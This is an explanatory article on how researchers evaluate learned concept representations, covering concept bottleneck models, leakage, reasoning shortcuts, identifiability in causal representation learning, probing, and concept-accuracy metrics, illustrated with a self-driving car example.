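# How to evaluate learned concept representations in machine learning

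## What is a learned concept, and how is one stored in a model?

In machine learning, a concept is a property of an input that people can understand, such as "a pedestrian is present" for a street photograph or "the wing is black" for a picture of a bird. An image file holds only pixel values, so a model that uses concepts must first learn from examples how to detect them. The concept representation is the number or vector the model computes for a concept. The ground-truth concept is the property's actual value for that input, which researchers know from human annotation or from the program that generated the data.

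People can read concept representations, correct them and reuse them in new tasks. These uses fail if a unit named "pedestrian" tracks something else, so researchers test what such units have learned. Three research communities do this testing, with different definitions of a good concept: neuro-symbolic AI, which combines neural networks with logical rules; explainable AI; and causal representation learning, which tries to recover the hidden variables that produced the data.

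### A car that must stop

*Symbol Grounding in Neuro-Symbolic AI* (Marconato, Morettin and colleagues, 2025) gives a simple example of a car that views the road through a dashboard camera and must stop whenever there is a red light or a pedestrian. Written as a formula, this rule is stop = red OR pedestrian.

A model for this task has two parts. The concept encoder is a neural network that turns the image into concept representations. In an example from Marconato and colleagues, it gives one image a 0.9 probability of containing a "red light" and a 0.2 probability of containing a "pedestrian". The label predictor then turns these values into an answer, and here it can be the rule itself. If the two probabilities are independent, the chance that the road has neither a red light nor a pedestrian is 0.1 × 0.8 = 0.08, so the model gives "stop" a probability of 0.92.

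The builders of a neuro-symbolic system typically write the rule that maps concepts to labels in advance, as prior knowledge. They usually train the system on the final labels alone. For example, the data record whether a car should have stopped, but not why. Other systems learn the label predictor from data too, and their builders supply concept labels for training.

Suppose a passenger sees that the red light the model detected is actually a shop sign. She changes the 0.9 to 0, the label predictor recomputes, and the probability of "stop" falls to 0.2. This is called a concept intervention, because she changed a concept's value inside the model without changing anything on the road.

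### The concept bottleneck model

*Concept Bottleneck Models* (Koh, Nguyen and colleagues, 2020) gave the two-part design its current name and a general recipe, although systems for recognising faces and animals had used the idea as early as 2009. In a concept bottleneck model (CBM), a concept encoder g maps the input x to k concept values, and a label predictor f computes the prediction from those k values alone, so that ŷ = f(g(x)).

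Koh and colleagues convert an ordinary network by resizing one of its layers to k units, one per concept, and adding a penalty whenever a unit's output differs from its concept label. Each training example needs an input x, concept labels c and an answer y. They used 36,369 knee x-rays with ten graded clinical findings, such as bone spurs, and 11,788 bird photographs with 112 yes-or-no attributes. After training, the model predicts the concepts from the input, so it no longer needs concept labels.

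Training uses two losses, or error scores. The task loss compares the predicted answer with the true one, and the concept loss does the same for each concept. Both are often cross-entropy, the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the true value. Suppose the image above shows a red light and no pedestrian. The concept loss is then −ln 0.9 − ln 0.8 = 0.33, and the task loss is −ln 0.92 = 0.08.

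Koh and colleagues compare three ways of using these losses. In independent training, the encoder learns to predict c from x, and the label predictor separately learns to predict y from the true c. At test time the label predictor has to work with predicted concepts all the same, which it has never met before. Sequential training removes this mismatch: the encoder learns first, and the label predictor then learns from the encoder's outputs, mistakes included. Joint training fits both parts at once by minimising

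task loss + λ × concept loss,

where the number λ sets how much the concepts count. At λ = 0 the concept labels drop out and the model is an ordinary network with a narrow layer in the middle. As λ grows very large, joint training approaches sequential training.

In the driving example, λ determines how strongly training penalizes swapping the two concepts. Suppose an encoder swaps them and outputs 0.2 for "red light" and 0.9 for "pedestrian". OR is symmetric, so the task loss is still 0.08, but the concept loss rises to −ln 0.2 − ln 0.1 = 3.91. With λ = 1, the total loss is 4.00 for the swapped encoder and 0.41 for the correct one, so training will strongly favor the correct encoder. With λ = 0.01, the totals are 0.12 and 0.09, and with λ = 0 they are equal.

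Researchers sometimes use low values of λ because they can improve accuracy. On the bird dataset, Koh and colleagues used λ = 0.01, and their joint model misclassified 19.9% of test images, compared with 24.0% for independent training and 24.3% for sequential training. A standard network without concept supervision misclassified 17.5%. Despite the low λ, the joint model predicted concepts accurately on this dataset. On the knee x-rays, they used λ = 1, and the joint and sequential models slightly outperformed the standard network.

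Concept labels are expensive to collect, and much recent work avoids them. *What's in the Bottle?* (Knab, Steinmann and colleagues, 2026), a survey of more than 100 papers on CBMs, distinguishes two purposes of a label: specifying which concepts the model should use and what they mean, and linking each concept to patterns in the data. Many newer systems use a language model to propose the concepts as a list of phrases. To link these phrases to the data, they use a vision-language model such as CLIP, which places images and text in one vector space, so the similarity between a photograph and the phrase "black wings" can serve as the concept score.

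### Five ways to store a concept

The simplest representation is a hard value, either 0 or 1. *A Closer Look at the Intervention Procedure of Concept Bottleneck Models* (2023) gives the usual conversion, in which scores of at least 0.5 become 1 and lower scores become 0. Hard values are easy to read, but they discard the encoder's uncertainty. If the encoder gives "red light" and "pedestrian" a probability of 0.45 each, both round to 0 and the car keeps driving, even though the probability that at least one is present is 1 − 0.55 × 0.55, or about 0.70, assuming the two are independent.

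A soft representation keeps the score, either as a probability between 0 and 1 or as a logit, the unbounded number from which a network computes that probability. Most of the models that Knab and colleagues review store concepts as continuous values like these. Such values can carry information beyond whether the concept is present, which researchers call leakage. For example, two images that both contain a red light can score 0.81 and 0.97, and a label predictor that learns from data may use the difference. In *Leakage and Interpretability in Concept-Based Models*, Parisini, Chakraborti and colleagues (2025) trained CBMs on a synthetic task with the same OR rule as the car. When they trained jointly with λ = 0.01, the scores for the first concept followed the task label more closely than the concept itself.

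Concept embedding models store each concept as a vector. Espinosa Zarlenga, Barbiero and colleagues (2022), in *Concept Embedding Models*, have the network compute two vectors per concept from the image, c⁺ for "present" and c⁻ for "absent", and from this pair a probability p that the concept is present. The label predictor receives the mixture

p c⁺ + (1 − p) c⁻.

Suppose c⁺ for "red light" is (2, 1) and c⁻ is (0, −1). With p = 0.9, the mixture is (1.8, 0.8). If the passenger corrects p to 0, the label predictor gets (0, −1) instead. Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues make such corrections at random during training to prepare the model for them. The network computes c⁺ and c⁻ afresh for every image, so the label predictor can receive different vectors for two images with the same corrected value of "red light". This matters a good deal for evaluation, because a correction sets p but doesn't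 determine all the information in the vector.

A hybrid model adds unlabelled units to its k labelled concept units, and the label predictor takes all of them as input. Designers add the extra units when they suspect that their concept list is incomplete. If the car's builders had labelled only red lights, they might hope that an extra unit would learn to detect pedestrians, but nothing guarantees that it will. In *Promises and Pitfalls of Black-Box Concept Learning Models*, Mahinpei, Clark and colleagues (2021) included one extra unit for one missing concept, and the unit did not consistently align with that concept over repeated runs. The extra units also make interventions less effective, because a person who corrects "red light" leaves those units unchanged.

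The last option needs no special architecture. *Interpretability Beyond Feature Attribution* (2017) looks for concepts in the activations of an ordinary trained network, which are the numbers a layer produces for an input. An analyst interested in stripes collects photographs of striped things and a set of random photographs, runs both sets through the network, and trains a linear classifier to tell their activations apart. The classifier's boundary is flat, and the direction perpendicular to it is the concept activation vector for "striped". A small model trained to detect a concept from a network's activations is called a probe.

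Such a direction depends on the examples the analyst collected, so *α-TCAV* (2026) treats it as a random quantity with a variance. *Explaining Explainability* (2024) adds that directions for one concept can be inconsistent across layers and entangled with those for other concepts. Koh and colleagues had earlier pointed out that even when a direction predicts a concept well, it may be unclear how to alter the activations to change only that concept, whereas in a CBM one can overwrite the concept's unit.

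### How much do the concepts tell about the answer?

Mutual information measures how much knowing one variable reduces uncertainty about another. It is measured in bits, where one bit is the uncertainty in one toss of a fair coin. Let H(Y) be the uncertainty about the answer Y, and H(Y | C) the average uncertainty that remains once the concept C is known. The mutual information is I(C; Y) = H(Y) − H(Y | C).

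In the car example, we treat "red" and "pedestrian" as independent fair coin flips. The car must stop in three of the four equally likely combinations, so the uncertainty about stopping is −0.75 log₂ 0.75 − 0.25 log₂ 0.25 = 0.811 bits. If we learn that the light is red, the car must stop and no uncertainty is left. If we learn that it is not red, the car must stop only if there is a pedestrian, which leaves 1 bit of uncertainty. The two cases are equally likely, so the average remaining uncertainty is 0.5 bits, and "red" supplies 0.811 − 0.5 = 0.311 bits.

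Measuring accuracy would not have revealed this, because a car that always stops is right 75% of the time, and so is the best policy based only on the light.

*In Defense of Information Leakage in Concept-based Models* (Espinosa Zarlenga, 2026) calls a set of concepts C complete when I(Y; X | C) is close to zero, meaning that the input X adds almost no information about the answer Y once the concepts are known. The set is incomplete when I(Y; X | C) > 0. In the example, this value is 0 when the set contains both "red" and "pedestrian", but 0.5 bits when it contains only "red", provided that the image shows whether anyone is on the road.

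The CBM design assumes completeness, which real datasets often lack. In a medical example from Parisini and colleagues, a model recommends cancer treatment from concepts that pathologists read off a local biopsy, such as tumour grade. But the right treatment also depends on whether the cancer has spread, which those concepts do not include. Espinosa Zarlenga considers incompleteness normal, since annotation is costly and nobody can list in advance every concept a future task will need.

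A CBM with an incomplete concept set can do better at its task than the true values of its concepts would allow. Mahinpei and colleagues showed this with three independent concepts, each true half the time, and a task whose answer is "yes" if at least two of them are true. They gave a CBM labels and units for only two of the concepts. They measured performance by AUC, the probability that a model ranks a random "yes" case above a random "no" case, with ties counting half. A separate network that saw the true values of the two concepts reached an AUC of 0.875, the most that those values allow. The jointly trained CBM reached 0.999, so its soft scores for the two concepts must also have carried information about the third.

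### Why task accuracy says little about the concepts

A model can therefore score well on its task even if its concepts hold more information than they should, or are wrong. Marconato, Vergari and colleagues (2023), in *Not All Neuro-Symbolic Concepts Are Created Equal*, note that a self-driving car can classify even an exhaustive training set perfectly while mistaking pedestrians for red lights. The mistake becomes visible when an ambulance reuses the same encoder under a rule that lets it ignore red lights in an emergency.

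A CBM can classify accurately even when its concepts are meaningless. In *Rethinking Concept Bottleneck Models*, Tapli, Bouniot and colleagues (2026) replaced a CBM's concept list with random strings of letters in one run and vocabulary from Roman law in another. Accuracy on ImageNet100, a set of photographs in 100 classes, stayed above 85% both times. They explain that in many recent CBMs, the concept encoder multiplies the image features by one matrix and the label predictor multiplies the result by another. Multiplying by two matrices in turn is equivalent to multiplying by a single matrix, so the model can act as a plain linear classifier on the image features, whatever its concepts are called.

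The collapse is complete only if the middle layer is wide enough to let all the useful features through. *Concept Flow Models* (Wang and Paschke, 2026) draws a consistent observation from earlier studies, that random concepts keep accuracy high as their number approaches the length of the image's feature vector. When Tapli and colleagues put a non-linear step into the encoder, irrelevant concepts lowered the model's accuracy on ImageNet100 by roughly 25 points. So the choice of concepts can affect task accuracy, but only in some architectures, and one can't tell from the accuracy alone whether a model has such an architecture.

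Papers on concept bottleneck models (CBMs) commonly report task accuracy, concept accuracy (whether the predicted concepts match their labels) and the effect of interventions (whether correcting the concepts improves the answer). An evaluator can also test whether the concepts mean what their names say when the model was trained with labels only for the answers, whether they recover the factors behind the data, whether they carry information they should not, and whether people understand them as the model uses them.

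## What counts as a good concept in each research tradition?

An evaluator has to decide what the car's "red light" unit is supposed to be before testing it. *Unifying Concept Representation Learning*, a 2026 workshop at ICLR, a leading machine-learning conference, states that the properties of a high-quality concept remain unclear and that the three fields studying concepts work mostly apart. Each field has its own definition, and it helps to apply all three to the encoder from the driving example that swaps its concepts, so that "red light" responds to pedestrians and "pedestrian" responds to red lights.

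### Neuro-symbolic AI: a symbol attached to the right thing

In a neuro-symbolic model, a concept is a variable in the logical rules that make up the prior knowledge. The car's rule contains nothing about what a red light looks like, and it would work just as well if its variables were called A and B.

In *The Symbol Grounding Problem*, the psychologist Stevan Harnad (1990) named this gap and asked how symbols that a system manipulates purely by their shape could have a meaning of their own, beyond what people read into them. He compared the system to someone trying to learn Chinese as a first language from a Chinese–Chinese dictionary, where every entry leads only to more characters. He proposed tying the elementary symbols to innate or learned feature detectors that pick out whatever reliably separates a category, such as horses, from things one might confuse with it. Longer descriptions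 could then combine the names of these categories.

Harnad was sketching a theory of the mind. Neuro-symbolic researchers ask a narrower question, which they can test: does the network turn on "red" when there is a red light? Marconato and colleagues make the question exact. Let c* be the true concept values, for example (1, 0) for a red light and no pedestrian. Take all the images that share these true values, and average the probabilities that the encoder gives to each possible pair. This average is

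α(c*) = E[g(x) | c*],

where g(x) is the encoder's distribution over pairs for image x. The encoder grounds its concepts correctly if α is the identity, which means that α(c*) puts all its probability on c* itself.

Suppose the encoder outputs 0.9 for "red light" and 0.2 for "pedestrian" on every image with a red light and no pedestrian. If the two probabilities are independent, the correct pair (1, 0) gets 0.9 × 0.8 = 0.72 instead of the ideal 1. The swapped encoder does much worse because it maps (1, 0) to (0, 1) and vice versa, yet the car still stops whenever it should. Marconato and colleagues use the term "reasoning shortcut" for such a map, which differs from the identity but preserves the right answers.

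This definition assumes that each image fully determines its concept values. If fog may be hiding a pedestrian, even an ideal encoder should assign some probability to both presence and absence, and α is then no longer the identity. The definition also covers concept combinations absent from the training data. If no training image shows a red light and a pedestrian together, an encoder may handle every training image correctly and still fail on that combination.

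Neuro-symbolic researchers care about grounding because it is easy to take for granted. In ordinary logic programming, a symbol means whatever the programmer intended, but a network can learn a different meaning. Marconato and colleagues give the example of a program that adds two handwritten digits, with ten variables for the left digit and ten for the right. A network trained only on the sums may use the left digit's variables for the right digit and vice versa. Its sums will still be correct and obey the rules of arithmetic, so the swap doesn't affect a user who wants only valid answers. This becomes a problem when someone relies on the variables' names. For example, an engineer might formally prove that a car always stops when "pedestrian" is on, but the proof applies to whatever that unit detects, which may not be pedestrians.

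### Explainable AI: a unit of explanation

In explainable AI, a concept is part of an explanation for a person. A heat map can show which pixels influenced a classifier, whereas "it has wheels" is a reason that someone can check and dispute. *A Unifying Framework of Concept-based Explainable AI with Completeness Guarantees* (Kůr, Kukučka and colleagues, 2026) defines a concept as any function from inputs to the interval [0, 1], where 0 means absent and 1 means present. The definition doesn't require a logical rule, an account of how the data arose, or even a name for the concept.

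Designers can build such functions into a model, as in a CBM, or analysts can read them out of a trained network with a probe. A linear probe computes w·z + β from the activations z and counts the concept as present if the result is positive. With w = (2, −1), β = −0.5 and activations (0.6, 0.3), the result is 1.2 − 0.3 − 0.5 = 0.4, so the concept is present. Analysts can also use an algorithm to find candidate concepts without labelled examples. ICE, for example, approximates the activations for a class of images as sums of a few non-negative components. People then name each component by looking at the images in which it is strongest.

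A good concept in this tradition is accurate, correctable through interventions, and faithful, meaning that the explanation describes what the model actually computes. Faithfulness is harder to define than the other two criteria.

To evaluate discovered concepts, Kůr and colleagues rebuild a layer's activations from the concepts alone, run the rest of the network on them, and compare the result with the original output. The root mean squared difference is the fidelity error. If the output changes by at most L units per unit of change in the activations, this error is at most L times the error in rebuilding them. For example, if L is 3 and the rebuilding error is 0.02, the fidelity error is at most 0.06.

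They also define a completeness error, the smallest error any predictor could reach when reproducing the model's outputs from the concepts. This kind of completeness differs from the condition I(Y; X | C) ≈ 0, which concerns the true answer Y. Concepts can fully account for a model's outputs even if the model is often wrong.

Even when the concepts jointly account for the output, it may be unclear how much each one contributes. A common way to measure this is occlusion, which sets one concept to zero and records how far the output falls. The car's OR rule can be written as r + p − rp, with r for "red" and p for "pedestrian". When both are present, the output is 1, and it stays at 1 if we remove either one, so each concept gets a contribution of 0. The contributions therefore sum to 0, even though removing both concepts would lower the output by 1. Kůr and colleagues prove that this mismatch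 disappears when the output is a weighted sum of the concept values plus a constant, and they bound its size for curved functions. So a poor set of contributions does not always mean that the concepts are poor.

Discovered concepts have no labels to match, so they need other criteria. *Towards Better Generalization and Interpretability in Unsupervised Concept-Based Models* (2025) proposes that they should capture key features of the input, support the task, and correspond to something people understand. Training on concept labels doesn't guarantee this last property, alignment, although the paper treats it as always present in CBMs trained that way. Mahinpei and colleagues found that units trained on labels for two concepts also contained information about a third.

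### Causal representation learning: a recovered cause

Causal representation learning assumes that hidden variables z = (z₁, …, z_d), called factors, generate each observation x = m(z) through an unknown function m. The factors may influence one another, as when a thermostat links the temperature of a room to the current in a heater. A concept is one of these factors, and a good encoder recovers it from x.

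Exact recovery is usually too much to ask. Suppose we double every value of z₁ and change m so that it first halves z₁. The observations are exactly the same as before, so no amount of data can reveal which scale is the true one. The same goes for the order of the factors. Researchers therefore allow a class of changes that they regard as harmless. According to the definition in Joshi, Saulus and colleagues (2026), *Who Guards the Guardians?*, an encoder g identifies the factors up to a class 𝒢 if

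g(m(z)) = h(z) for some h in 𝒢.

Three classes are standard:

- **Permutation and rescaling:** h(z) = PDz, where the matrix P reorders the factors and the diagonal matrix D multiplies each by a non-zero number.
- **Elementwise nonlinear:** h(z) = (h₁(z_π(1)), …, h_d(z_π(d))), where π reorders the factors and each h_j is a smooth invertible function of one factor.
- **Affine:** h(z) = Bz + t, where B is an invertible matrix and t is a constant vector.

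To see the difference, take two factors and raise the second from 3 to 4.

| Class | Example of h(z₁, z₂) | Output at (2, 3) | Output at (2, 4) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Permutation and rescaling | (−z₂, 2z₁) | (−3, 4) | (−4, 4) |
| Elementwise nonlinear | (z₂³, e^z₁) | (27, 7.39) | (64, 7.39) |
| Affine | (z₁ + z₂, z₁ − z₂) | (5, −1) | (6, −2) |

In the first two rows only one coordinate changes, so each coordinate still represents one factor. In the affine row both change, so neither coordinate is a concept by itself, though the encoder has lost no information, since half the sum of the two coordinates gives back z₁. An affine guarantee is enough for training a linear probe on the representation, but reading a concept from a single unit requires one of the other two guarantees.

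Theorems in this field prove that a learning method will recover the factors up to a given class of transformations, provided that the data meet certain conditions. These conditions take the place of concept labels. For example, the learner may need to know the order of observations in time or have some auxiliary information about each one. Researchers accept these requirements because a true causal variable should behave predictably when someone intervenes on it or when circumstances change. If the car's encoder has separated traffic lights from pedestrians, it should still work in a city where people often cross on red.

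However, a recovered factor isn't necessarily a concept that people use. Joshi and colleagues describe a circuit with measurable temperature, resistance, current and voltage. Temperature fixes the resistance, and resistance and current together fix the voltage, so only two of these quantities can vary freely. An encoder that keeps only temperature and current loses no information, but one that represents all four is also correct. Which description is better depends on the task and can't be determined from the representation alone.

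The factors also have no names. *Sample-efficient Learning of Concepts with Theoretical Guarantees* (2025) names them afterwards. It assumes that each human concept corresponds to one causal variable, up to order and an elementwise transformation. Labels are then needed only to match variables to concepts and fit a separate regression for each pair, which leaves far less to learn from them than training an encoder on raw images would. The paper also extends the method to concepts that depend on a group of variables.

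### The swapped encoder under each definition

| | Neuro-symbolic AI | Explainable AI | Causal representation learning |
|---|---|---|---|
| What a concept is | A variable in given logical rules | A property that people can use in an explanation | A hidden variable that generated the data |
| Where the truth comes from | The intended meaning of each symbol, checked against annotations or a data generator | Human annotations, or human judgement for discovered concepts | The data-generating process, usually a simulator in tests |
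| What supervision the field assumes | Answers and rules, usually no concept labels | Concept labels, text descriptions, or none | No factor labels, but extra structure such as time order or several environments |
| What success means | The map from true to predicted concepts is the identity | The concepts are accurate, faithful and open to correction | The encoder recovers the factors up to an allowed class |
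| What researchers call failure | Reasoning shortcut | Inaccuracy, leakage or unfaithfulness | Non-identifiability or entanglement |

The encoder that swaps "pedestrian" and "red light" fails in neuro-symbolic AI because its map from true to learned concepts is not the identity. In explainable AI, it fails on accuracy and gives false explanations, as when the car stops for a pedestrian but reports a red light. Its completeness error could still be zero, because the two units together hold all the information the rule needs. In causal representation learning, it succeeds completely because a swap is a permutation, which this tradition allows. Correct grounding is therefore the strictest form of identifiability, in which the only allowed map is the identity.

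Rescaling causes a similar disagreement. If a unit outputs 0.4 for every image with a red light and 0.1 for every other image, it has recovered the factor up to an elementwise transformation. But an evaluator who counts scores of at least 0.5 as "present" will conclude that the unit never detects a red light. Scores from one field therefore can't simply replace scores from another.

### Concepts as subspaces

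Users often don't need to recover every factor, since an image may depend on a thousand hidden variables when a user cares about five properties. Rajendran, Buchholz and colleagues (2024), in *Learning Interpretable Concepts*, keep identifiability but don't require concepts to be causal variables. They assume only that each observation x has a latent vector z, with x = m(z), and that concepts are linear in z. The linearity assumption comes from many experiments in which trained networks appeared to encode concepts as directions.

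Formally, their concept is a linear map A, and an observation satisfies the concept with value b if

Az = b.

If A has a single row a, the concept is an "atom", and b is one number, such as the intensity of red. For example, if a = (1, 0, 1), the latent vectors (2, 5, 1) and (0, −4, 3) both give a·z = 3, so their images are equally red although they differ in other ways. All the vectors with this value form a plane, and a different intensity gives a parallel plane. "Small dark red object" combines two atoms, so its A has two rows, one for redness and one for size.

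The data consist of an unfiltered collection and several filtered ones, for example a set of images selected for being dark red. The filter may be noisy, because someone who selects images by redness will misjudge some of them. Rajendran and colleagues prove that with n atoms, n + 2 datasets are typically enough to recover every atom's value up to order, scale and a constant shift. For five atoms that means seven datasets, even if the latent space has 1,000 dimensions. Causal representation learning would typically need about 1,000 datasets. Fewer are enough here because the rest of the latent space is left undetermined.

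The theorem requires Gaussian noise, linearly independent atoms, and filters that vary enough. In particular, for any two atoms, some dataset must filter on the first without filtering on the second. If every "red" dataset were also a "small" dataset, one could not separate redness from smallness.

Rajendran and colleagues tested the method on synthetic data with two to four concepts and three to eight latent dimensions. The average correlation between recovered and true concept values ranged from 0.86 to 0.98. They also used the framework to adjust activations in LLaMA, a 7-billion-parameter language model, to make its answers more truthful. Accuracy on a multiple-choice test of truthfulness rose from 25.7% to 29.5%, compared with 28.8% for the best earlier technique they tried. The language-model experiment is weaker evidence for the definition because they assumed that truthfulness is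 linear. The synthetic tests used far fewer dimensions than the thousand-dimensional case that makes the theorem attractive.

Other recent work also treats a concept as a region of activation space. *MAxBench* (2026), a benchmark for recovering concepts such as days of the week, requires a concept's representation to be complete and exclusive, meaning that it holds all the information about the concept and nothing unrelated. *In-Context Learning Operates as Concept Subspace Learning* (2026) studies a setting in which several tasks share one concept subspace, and proves that the tasks can reveal the subspace only up to rotation. Rotating the axes and adjusting each task's coefficients to match leaves every prediction unchanged, so the individual axes have no fixed meaning. By contrast, Rajendran and colleagues can single out individual atoms because their datasets filter on different combinations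 of them.

### Interpretability as agreement with a user

Barbiero, Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues (2025), in *Foundations of Interpretable Models*, start from the person who has to understand the model. Let F be the model, u the user's own way of reasoning, and τ a translation from the model's variables into the user's words. The model is interpretable to this user if

τ(F(x)) = u(τ(x)) for every x.

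In the car, F might take the concept values (1, 0) and output 1. We can translate the output as "stop". Or we can translate the input as "a red light and no pedestrian" and let the passenger work out that the car should stop. If the two results always match, she can predict the model's output. Barbiero and colleagues call this property inference equivariance, and they treat interpretability as a matter of degree, since the results may match on only some inputs.

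Checking the equation on raw pixels is infeasible, because there are 2¹⁰⁰ (about 10³⁰) possible black-and-white images of just 10 × 10 pixels. The theory introduces concepts to make the test feasible. If ten yes-or-no concepts carry all the information that the task needs, there are only 1,024 cases to check.

One research tradition takes its definition of a concept from formal concept analysis, a branch of mathematics. A concept pairs a set of sentences T with a set of objects M. M contains exactly the objects for which every sentence in T is true, and T contains exactly the sentences that are true of every object in M. For example, four street photographs might show a red light only, a pedestrian only, both, and neither, and the available sentences might be "red light", "pedestrian" and "must stop". "Red light" is true of two photographs, and "must stop" is also true of both, so the concept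 pairs those two photographs with "red light" and "must stop".

A translation is sound if it changes the words but keeps the objects they refer to. For example, "red" can be translated as the Latin *rubrum* but not as *unum* ("one"). Barbiero and colleagues also describe how an encoder should respond to changes in the input. Rotating an image of a red object should not change the concept "red", but changing a red background to blue should change the colour concepts accordingly. *The Standard Interpretable Model* (2026) extends this requirement to the output: if turning an apple upside down changes none of the concepts that the model and user share, the model's prediction should not change.

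Agreement on answers doesn't guarantee that the concepts mean the same thing. Under the OR rule, a passenger who trusts the labels on the swapped units will still predict every stop correctly. Barbiero and colleagues acknowledge this problem with a similar example, in which the meanings of the Latin words for "none" and "one" are swapped and all the answers still agree. Their account does not itself solve this grounding problem, so they add a separate alignment step that selects the right translation, using concept labels during training or a probe afterwards.

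*Actionable Interpretability Must Be Defined in Terms of Symmetries* (Barbiero, Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues, 2026), a follow-up by some of the same researchers, adds three conditions to inference equivariance. The model's variables should keep only the information that the task needs, they should have the same meaning in the model as they do for the user, and the model should belong to a family of functions that the user can reason about. The paper illustrates the last condition with a model that computes "exactly one of the two inputs is true". A student who can think only in weighted sums cannot reproduce this function, so the model is not interpretable to them. It is interpretable to a researcher who can also think in piecewise-linear functions.

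The paper hypothesizes that the four conditions are sufficient and calls on other researchers to validate this formally. It also answers the objection that interpretability depends too much on the user and the task to be defined mathematically, pointing out that three of the four conditions already refer to a particular user. This makes the definition flexible, but the theory takes the user's mental models as given, and only experiments with people can show what those are.

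## Do the predicted concepts match the labels?

The most common test of a concept encoder compares its outputs with annotations on held-out images. Espinosa Zarlenga calls this agreement concept fidelity. Researchers usually measure it with accuracy, F1 or AUC, but these metrics can rank two detectors in opposite orders.

### Accuracy, F1 and AUC

Suppose 50 of 1,000 street photographs show a red light. A detector that always outputs "absent" is right on 950 of them, so its accuracy is 95%. Another detector finds 40 of the 50 red lights but raises 60 false alarms. It makes 70 mistakes, so its accuracy is 93%, lower than that of the first detector, which finds no red lights.

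The F1 score avoids this by leaving out the images on which the detector correctly answers "absent". It combines precision, the share of detections that are right, with recall, the share of red lights that the detector finds:

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall).

The useful detector has a precision of 40/100 = 0.4 and a recall of 40/50 = 0.8, which gives an F1 of 0.53. The constant detector finds no positives, so its F1 is 0.

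AUC measures only how well the scores rank images with the concept above images without it. The constant detector gives every image the same score, so every comparison is a tie and its AUC is 0.5. The unit described earlier, which outputs 0.4 for every red light and 0.1 for everything else, has an F1 of 0 at the usual threshold but a perfect AUC of 1. Debole, Passerini and colleagues (2025), in *If Concept Bottlenecks are the Question, are Foundation Models the Answer?*, prefer AUC because it handles rare concepts and works for models that output similarity scores instead of probabilities. But a detector of a rare concept can have a high AUC despite many false alarms. The useful detector's yes-or-no answers have an AUC of 0.87, even though 60% of its detections are false alarms. A confusion matrix is needed to see what a failing unit responds to instead, because none of these scores shows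 that.

### Scoring concepts in a network without a bottleneck

An ordinary network has no unit designated for a concept such as "striped", so the evaluator trains a probe on the network's activations and scores the probe on new images. If the probe predicts the concept accurately, the activations contain the concept in a form that this kind of probe can read. The network may still not use it. For example, a classifier might encode the weather in a street photograph even if the weather affects none of its answers.

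*Interpretability Beyond Feature Attribution* introduced testing with concept activation vectors (TCAV), which measures whether a network's output is sensitive to a concept. The analyst takes the direction v for "striped", computes the gradient of the network's "zebra" score with respect to the activations, and takes the dot product of the two. If v = (0.8, 0.6) and the gradient for one photograph is (0.3, −0.2), the product is 0.24 − 0.12 = 0.12. Because the product is positive, a small step towards "striped" would raise the zebra score. The TCAV score is the share of zebra photographs with a positive product. Analysts repeat the procedure with different sets of random photographs and discard concepts whose scores look like those of random directions. TCAV uses only the sign of each product, so a tiny sensitivity counts as much as a large one.

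A probe can also learn the concept by itself, especially if it is a large network. Hewitt and Liang proposed control tasks in 2019 to detect this in probes of language models. For bird photographs, a control task could assign "yes" or "no" to each species at random. The answers match no concept, so a probe that predicts them for new photographs must have memorised which species got which answer. Suppose a large probe scores 93% on "striped" and 90% on the control task, while a linear probe scores 90% and 62%. The linear probe's result is better evidence about the network, because the gap between its two scores is 28 points, compared with 3 for the large probe.

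A probe's failure is also hard to interpret. Skirzyński, Cheon and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring What Matters*, trained concept embedding models on pictures of robots with six kinds of feet, then tested them on pictures that also included four new kinds. A probe trained on the new kinds could tell from the embeddings whether the feet were pointy or flat with 99% accuracy. A probe trained on the familiar kinds was between 30% and 90% accurate on the new ones. The embeddings contained the information, but in a form that the second probe had not learned to use.

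### How good are the labels?

All these scores depend on the labels being right. Skirzyński and colleagues examined the ten datasets that CBM papers use most, and found noisy annotations in six and subjective concepts in eight. Users may also interpret the name of a subjective concept differently from the annotators, which only a user study can reveal.

The bird dataset, CUB, is the most popular of the ten. To smooth out inconsistent annotations, Koh and colleagues gave every photograph of a species the same 112 values, chosen by majority vote. A photograph therefore counts as "black legs" if the species usually has them, even when a branch hides the legs. *SUB* (Bader, Girrbach and colleagues, 2025) compared these values with the original annotations of individual photographs. Overall, 82.5% agreed, but agreement is easy when most attributes are absent from most birds. For 17 attributes,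 the paper also compared only photographs of species that are supposed to have the attribute, and just 57.5% of the individual annotations agreed. The mismatches include both annotators' mistakes and real differences between photographs.

Species-level labels also mean that the test may measure only species recognition. "Black wings" becomes a list of species, much like a control task, so a network that recognises the species can predict every concept correctly without detecting the features themselves. The knee x-ray labels don't have this problem because they describe each image separately.

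Labels from vision-language models contain other errors. Debole and colleagues compared labels from three such models with human annotations, using the same list of concepts for each. The table gives average precision, then average recall.

| Model | Birds (CUB) | Celebrity faces (CelebA) | Computer-drawn shapes (Shapes3d) |
|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP | 0.53, 0.58 | 0.58, 0.65 | 0.32, 0.30 |
| Grounding DINO | 0.97, 0.90 | 0.56, 0.54 | 0.18, 0.64 |
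| LLaVA | 0.92, 0.66 | 0.69, 0.67 | 0.13, 0.13 |

Grounding DINO labels birds nearly as well as a human annotator but does poorly on simple coloured shapes, perhaps because the drawn images look unlike its training data. Larger models might do better, but builders of CBMs seldom use them because of the cost. If an evaluator treats LLaVA's labels as correct, an encoder that copies LLaVA perfectly will score 100% despite repeating all of its mistakes.

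A small number of expert labels can help a lot. In *Concepts Worth Having*, Debole, Passerini and colleagues (2026) ignore the vision-language model's answers but keep its embeddings, the vectors it computes for images. They then use a Gaussian process, a statistical method that also estimates the uncertainty of its predictions, to predict concepts in other images from the experts' labels. The similarity of two images at distance d is proportional to exp(−d²/2ρ²). With ρ = 1, it falls to 0.61 of its maximum at distance 1 and to 0.01 at distance 3, so labels on nearby images count far more. With expert labels for as little as 1% of the data, this method predicted concepts more accurately than CBMs that relied on the vision-language model's labels. Its probabilities were also better calibrated, meaning that concepts with a score of 0.8 came closer to being present 80% of the time.

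### Does the model see the attribute or guess it from the species?

Bader and colleagues tested this by making pictures of birds with one attribute changed, such as a blue jay with a yellow crown. Image generators given such a request tend to draw an ordinary blue jay, so they generated two pictures side by side, one of the blue jay and one of a bird that could naturally have a yellow crown. In the early steps, they averaged the two pictures wherever these were similar, then let them diverge. After automatic and human checks, 38,400 pictures of 33 species remained.

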